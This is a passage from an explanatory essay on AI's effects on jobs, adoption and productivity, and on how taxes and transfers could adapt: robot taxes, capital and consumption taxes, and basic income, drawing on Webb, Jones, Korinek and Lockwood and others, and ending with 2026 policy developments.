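This result could miss some of AI's effects. Firms might stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work later, and many people use chatbots at firms that have no policy on them. The data also end in December 2024, when the models were far less capable than they are now. Still, this is the only one of these studies that has data on which firms adopted AI, and it gives a good reason to doubt that AI caused most of the early decline.

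### Older workers or new entrants

Webb's scores showed older workers as more exposed to AI than younger ones. This seems to conflict with what he told Rodriguez and colleagues, which was that occupations shrink mostly because employers don't replace workers who leave, much as he had said of cashiers in 2015. Older workers would keep the jobs they knew, and young people would go into something else.

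Both can be true, because the scores show who holds the exposed jobs, while the second argument is about who loses out when the number of those jobs falls. The ADP data support the second argument. Hiring of young people into exposed jobs fell, but young workers left or lost those jobs no more often than before. The number of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of jobs rose by about 10%.

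Webb's optimism about the young looks less justified. He thought that a young person in a city who lost one kind of job would have plenty of others. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of young workers' losses in more exposed ones. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds still ended about 2% lower, while employment in every older group grew.

Older workers may not stay safe either. Schmidt and colleagues followed age groups through past censuses and found that exposure to new technology reduced employment among people already in the occupation, most of all among the oldest. They measured changes over decades, and ChatGPT is four years old. Webb noted that when a large plant closes, its workers often take a lasting pay cut of around 25%, and that the worst off are older people in towns with one big employer. He expected language models to do less harm of this kind because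 office work tends to be in cities.

Of the studies discussed here, only Albanesi and colleagues use Webb's scores to examine differences by age. From 2011 to 2019, more exposed occupations grew strongly if their workers were relatively young and hardly at all if they were older. The study compares occupations and does not follow individual workers, but it shows no sign that earlier AI was shutting out beginners.

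Experienced workers have mostly kept their jobs and base pay. This matters for Webb's tax problem because they earn more and pay more tax than 23-year-olds. Entry-level employment could fall a good deal before government revenue fell much.

### How quickly people have adopted AI

In 2023 Webb expected the economic effects of AI to take a long time, because the effects of earlier technologies had. Electricity (counting from 1894) and computers (from 1971) each took about 30 years to reach half of their potential users. Automatic telephone switching, invented in 1892, took longer. The number of human operators in the United States peaked in 1920, and the last ones worked until about 1980. The telephone company AT&T had to pay to convert each exchange, which made sense in a city long before it did in a village with one operator. The company also had to reorganise the work operators did besides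 connecting calls.

Webb thought language models might spread faster because they can do many things from the first day, and a person working alone can use one without building anything. But large organisations find it expensive to change their systems. One consultant told him that a failed software upgrade had cost each partner in the firm about the price of a Ferrari.

The 30-year comparison has already failed for simple use of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which close to half of American workers use AI, only a few years after ChatGPT appeared. But trying a chatbot is a much smaller step than rewiring a factory. Humlum and Vestergaard found that at Danish workplaces with no AI policy, about 40% of workers had used a chatbot for work, but only 7% used one daily. Even where employers provided chatbots, training and encouragement, daily use was 28%. Most users who saved time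 spent that time on other tasks, so jobs can change a lot before hours or pay do.

Webb also expected professions and regulators to slow adoption. He asked whether a language model would be legally allowed to prescribe medicine within ten years, though he thought the technology was already nearly good enough.

Utah has allowed a narrow version after three years, in a pilot that began in October 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026). A pilot in one state is far from general permission, so Webb's question is still open, with about seven years left.

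### Productivity and explosive growth

If AI were already transforming production, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. In August 2023 Webb told Rodriguez and colleagues that he saw no sign of this in the productivity or GDP figures. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a similar finding from a 2026 study by Yotzov and colleagues, in which many firms had adopted generative AI but saw little effect on their productivity.

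Webb also described a poll of leading economists, nearly all of whom doubted that AI would have a very large effect on GDP in the near future. He joked that economists would fall off their chairs if American growth reached 5%. A jump in GDP would not necessarily mean that AI had made people more productive, though, because building data centres also adds to GDP.

AI could still matter a lot, even though no effect is visible so far. Computers and software made up almost none of America's capital stock in 1970, about 2% in 1990 and 8% in 2000, so their effects had decades to build. Webb warned that economic statistics would be among the last places a big change appeared.

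Webb was more doubtful about explosive growth, the idea that AI will automate research and so speed up all other invention. The researcher Tom Davidson had made this case to the same interviewers. Webb agreed that language models would greatly accelerate research, but he did not expect growth of 30% a year to continue indefinitely, because people have to adopt each invention before it raises output. Rodriguez objected that reluctant users eventually retire. Webb replied that by then the next generation would be resisting newer inventions.

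This reply shows only that growth would come later. If every invention took 20 years to spread, the economy would still grow at the pace of invention 20 years earlier. Growth would stay low permanently only if there were a limit on how much change people and firms could absorb at once. Webb suggested such a limit elsewhere in the interview. He said that an economy cannot stop producing food and flights while it retools, and has only so much money and labour to spare. That is a better argument than the one about reluctance, but it would be weaker if machines could do most of the retooling.

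## How taxes and transfers should change as machines replace workers

Economists have since studied several parts of the problem Webb took on in 2015. His trap depends most on the claim that taxes slow progress by discouraging the people who create it.

### Taxes and new ideas

In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb treat long-run growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. They found that research productivity was falling in every case they examined. Growth has continued because the number of researchers has risen, so a tax that led researchers to work less could slow growth considerably.

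In *Taxing Top Incomes in a World of Ideas*, Charles Jones (2022) turned this concern into a formula for the top rate of income tax. In his model, entrepreneurs turn basic science into products because they hope to get rich. A higher top rate makes them try less hard, which hurts everyone because anyone can benefit from an idea once it exists. Jones assumes that research subsidies cannot fully replace the hope of a high income, because much innovation happens outside formal research. Walmart, for example, reported no research spending in 2018.

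The top rate that raises the most revenue is

*t* = [1 − *b* × *η* × (1 − *s*)/*h*] / [1 + *η* × *s*/*h*]

Here *b* is the tax rate on ordinary income (20%), *s* is top earners' share of all income (15%), and *h* is the share of all income that the top rate applies to (10%). The important term is *η*, the percentage by which GDP rises when top earners keep 1% more of each extra dollar. If ideas play no role, *η* is 0.03 and the best rate is 91%. In Jones's main case, which includes ideas, *η* is 0.13 and the best rate drops to 65%.

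The rate that is best for workers is much lower, at 9%, because slower innovation also reduces their pay before tax. For comparison, the top federal rate set in 2017 was 37%, according to SIEPR's *How to set top tax rates without deterring innovation*. In Jones's example, raising the top rate from 50% to 75% would, before anyone changes their behaviour, bring in an extra 2.5% of GDP, enough to raise the incomes of the poorer half of the population by about 5%. But in the long run it would lower GDP per person by about 7%, leaving the poorer half worse off.

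Jones does not recommend the 9% rate. The figure ranges from 50% to −26% (a subsidy for high earners), depending on how strongly effort responds to tax, and the evidence on that is mixed. Akcigit and colleagues found large responses among inventors, while Bell and colleagues argued that taxes have little effect on who becomes one. Jones also compares only long-run outcomes, which is a serious omission for anyone planning a transition. Someone who loses their job this year would benefit from redistribution at once, but might wait decades to benefit from faster innovation.

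His model makes Webb's trap look less severe in one respect. If ideas keep getting harder to find, long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. A higher tax then leaves the economy permanently smaller than it would have been, but does not permanently lower its growth rate.

Jones's model also gives a rough idea of how far the premise weakens as AI does more of the research. The best top tax rate depends on innovators' average response to tax, weighted by each group's share of new ideas. If AI produced half of the new ideas and did not respond to taxes on personal income, Jones's formula would raise the best top rate for workers from 9% to about 40%. If AI produced all of them, the rate would be 76%.

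This leaves out the owners of the AI, whom taxes on profits could discourage. People may also remain essential to research for some time. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes work by Jones and Tonetti in which the tasks AI cannot do hold back everything else. If only a person can run a certain experiment, that person's effort limits how fast the research goes. Farboodi, Koh and Xia's model suggests this may not last as long, because people doing the remaining tasks generate the data later used to automate those tasks.

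### Whether to tax the machines

Bill Gates has proposed taxing robots to replace the revenue lost when they take people's jobs. The classic argument against this comes from Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed in 1971 that a government with enough other taxes should not tax the goods firms use in production.

Suppose a firm can get a job done for $100 with a worker or $90 with a machine, and the worker could do something equally valuable elsewhere. A 20% tax on the machine raises its cost to $108, so the firm keeps the worker. The economy wastes $10, and the government collects nothing. The government would do better to let the firm buy the machine untaxed, then tax and redistribute some of the gain.

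To have "enough other taxes", though, the government would have to be able to tax each kind of labour at its own rate. Actual income taxes treat a machinist and a designer alike if they earn the same, so they cannot directly compensate people for working in an occupation that automation hurts. A tax on robots can help by raising machinists' pay relative to designers'.

Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, studied an economy in which robots replace people in routine jobs and make other workers more productive. Their result depends on the assumption that people choose an occupation before they start work and can never change it. In the 2020 revision of the paper, the best robot tax is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the one after. It then falls to zero, because everyone who chose routine work before the policy began has retired and the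 government wants younger people to have a reason to choose other work.

A government might struggle to keep to this schedule, because in every later decade some routine workers could no longer switch, and it would be tempted to extend the tax for their sake. Rebelo and his co-authors also reject Gates's reason for the tax, because automation in their model raises total tax revenue. This contradicts Webb's trap, but routine workers in their model can keep working for lower pay, whereas Webb was worried about people who could find no work at all.

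In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2022) make few assumptions about how robots and workers combine, though they too assume that the income tax cannot distinguish between kinds of labour. The right tax on robots then depends on how much robots change wages at each level of pay, an effect other economists had already estimated. In the April 2022 draft, the tax is between 3.78% and 6.42%. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), MIT's account of the published paper, gives 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, so the exact number deserves little weight. The right tax may fall as robots spread, because each extra robot then has less effect on inequality.

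Studies have so far found little effect of AI on pay, so there is not yet much to put into the formula. But a government that waited for clear estimates could miss the years when the tax would be most useful.

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, justify taxing automation on efficiency grounds alone. They assume that displaced workers take time to move to new occupations and cannot borrow enough to live on in the meantime. A firm decides whether to automate by comparing costs and profits at the market interest rate, and ignores that its workers will lose income in the years when they can least afford to. Firms therefore automate too quickly.

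The best tax on automation in their model starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway to its final level. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. The government could give displaced workers the same gain through wage supplements, but these would cost about $20,000 each.

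The government would not need this tax if it could lend displaced workers enough money or support them properly while they retrained. That seems better where it is possible, because it does not delay useful technology. But governments often find it hard to do, which is the main reason to take the tax seriously.

Nakatani and Miyamoto, in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, conclude that the best robot tax is zero because taxing robots discourages too much investment. But they look at the long run, and in the other two models with a timetable the tax has also fallen to zero by then, so the case for taxing robots applies only during the transition.

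None of this clearly applies to AI. Robots mostly replaced low-paid workers, whereas Webb's scores show that well-paid workers are more exposed to AI. If AI holds down engineers' wages relative to cleaners', a tax on AI would tend to widen that gap again. The young people who have had trouble getting hired since 2022 can still choose another occupation, which weakens Rebelo and colleagues' argument in their case, but few of them have savings, which strengthens Beraja and Zorzi's.

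### Taxing capital as well as wages

A small, temporary tax on machines would not pay for a large population without work. For that, a government needs a bigger tax base. In the earlier wage-tax example, the government paid everyone without work 40% of a wage. Suppose that it also taxes capital income, such as profits and rent, at the same rate as wages. If *k* is total capital income divided by total wages, the budget balances when

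*t* = 0.4*u* / [(1 − *u*)(1 + *k*)]

The table shows the tax rate when half of the population has no work.

| Capital income compared with total wages | Wages as a share of all income | Tax rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 40% |
| Equal | 50% | 20% |
| Three times as large | 25% | 10% |

The American economy is already close to the middle row, since employee pay and benefits make up roughly half of gross domestic income. This is one measure of the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. Not all of the other half is available to tax, because it includes the earnings of the self-employed, which are partly pay for work, and money that firms need to replace worn-out equipment.

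Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show what a falling labour share does to a government that relies on wages. If *L* is the labour share and *ε* measures how strongly people's hours respond to their pay after tax, the most that a tax on labour can raise, as a share of output, is

*R* = *L* / (1 + *εL*)

If *ε* is 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, the maximum revenue is 40% of output when the labour share is 50%, but under 10% of output when the labour share is 10%. This supports Webb's fear about the tax base. But output might grow enormously at the same time, and if it reached a little over four times its original size, the smaller share would raise as much money as before.

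### The case against capital taxes and the replies to it

Economists have long worried that taxing capital income reduces investment. The tax's effect compounds over time. Someone who invests $100 at 5% has $432 after 30 years, but a 20% tax on each year's return cuts this to $324, a quarter less. This makes saving for the distant future much less attractive. If people respond by investing less, workers have fewer machines to work with and may earn less. The tax base also shrinks. If capital income fell by a quarter, the government would need a tax rate of about 27% instead of 20% to raise the same revenue.

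Korinek and Lockwood therefore prefer to tax consumption as the labour share falls. A constant consumption tax takes the same proportion whether people spend their money now or in 30 years, so it does not penalise saving. It also reaches people who live off their wealth. A tax that adds 25% to prices works like a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% tax on the wealth people already have. Korinek and Lockwood roughly calculate that replacing every American tax with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5%.

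If production no longer used any labour, consumption taxes in their model should be as high as possible. The government would share the revenue equally, and in the limit everyone would consume the same amount. This would not work in a real economy, because people would evade the tax or make more things at home.

Once consumption taxes reach a practical limit, some tax on capital income becomes worthwhile, because a low rate does very little harm for the money it raises. The damage from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate, so doubling a small tax about doubles the revenue but quadruples the damage. Atolia, Holland and Kreamer find a case for a heavier capital tax in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*. When a majority of voters chooses the policy in their model, the best long-run plan taxes capital more heavily than labour and pays workers a partial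 basic income.

Another reply is that much of the income from AI may be rent. Economists use this word for income above what an owner needed to make an investment worthwhile, such as monopoly profits. A government can tax rents heavily without discouraging investment, but rents are hard to recognise. An AI company's huge profits might come from market power, or they might be the reward for a gamble that most companies lost.

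The same reasoning helps sort proposals to tax AI. A tax on a household's chatbot subscription is a consumption tax, while a tax on data-centre chips is a capital tax that makes AI more expensive for every business that uses it. Korinek and Lockwood would start with consumption taxes and keep taxes on chips and robots mainly for a much more extreme future.

In that future, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most valuable work, owns or controls most capital and reinvests nearly everything. A consumption tax would then miss most of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing this capital to harvesting a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest version, the best tax is about 4% of the capital each year, which is a common estimate of the rate at which people discount the future. If the capital grew by 20% a year,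 the tax would take about a quarter of the growth. With a different but standard assumption about people's preferences, the best rate is 11%. These figures are very speculative, but they show that even an economy without human workers could support people through taxes.

Korinek and Lockwood keep tax rates constant within each stage to simplify the mathematics. They describe where a tax system might end up but not how fast to change it, and the pace of change was a large part of Webb's question.

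### What to pay people

The earlier example paid a benefit only to people without work. Korinek and Lockwood assume instead that everyone receives the same payment. If half the population is out of work and capital income equals wages, paying everyone 40% of a wage would double the tax rate from 20% to 40%. But people would have more reason to work because they would keep the payment when they took a job, so working would leave them better off by 60% of a wage, compared with 40% when only people without work are paid. The drawback is a heavier tax on capital.

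Some economists would rather pay people only if they work, to preserve the other benefits of having a job. Korinek and Juelfs argue that this makes sense only if work has benefits people fail to consider for themselves, such as social ties or political stability.

A government could also buy shares in AI companies and pay everyone from the returns. The returns would be large if AI transformed the economy and small if it did not, so the shares would be a kind of insurance. The government would have to buy them early, before their prices reflected the boom it was insuring against.

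### Policy in 2026

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement calling for action on the economic effects of AI. They warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. One signatory, the Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz, complained that the statement "doesn't establish any principle that the government should seek" (Guggenheim, 2026, *AI's Economic Reckoning*).

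Kurz has a point, although a more specific statement would probably have attracted fewer signatures. Economists who agree that governments should prepare still disagree about whether to tax capital at all. Kurz's own principle is that companies should design AI to help workers rather than replace them. According to Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, taxes on labour-replacing technology could push companies in this direction, but only early in a transition, while human labour is still worth a good deal.

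Another signatory, the economist Daron Acemoglu, told Guggenheim that AI could definitely do 10% of tasks or jobs within ten years. Even if all those jobs disappeared and nothing replaced them, the tax rate in the wage-tax example would only have to be about 4%. Webb's trap would occur only with far more automation than Acemoglu expects.

A few proposals are more concrete. Windfall Trust reports that South Korea's prime minister has suggested linking a basic income to a tax on AI wealth, and that Anthropic has published a policy framework with different measures for three levels of unemployment. Tying policy to unemployment makes sense when forecasts differ so much, if governments agree on the measures in advance.

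Britain has started with research, setting up the AI Economics Institute in June 2026. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) calls it the first government-backed institute of its kind. The Treasury and the science department run it, and Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, chairs it. It will collect evidence on jobs, productivity and growth, and model how different paths for AI could affect the economy, but it will not set policy.

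Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have agreed to work with the institute. Their data on how people use their products is far more detailed than any official survey's, but they have a stake in what the government concludes, so independent data will also matter. The institute plans to explore what data Britain's tax authority and statistics office could share with researchers.
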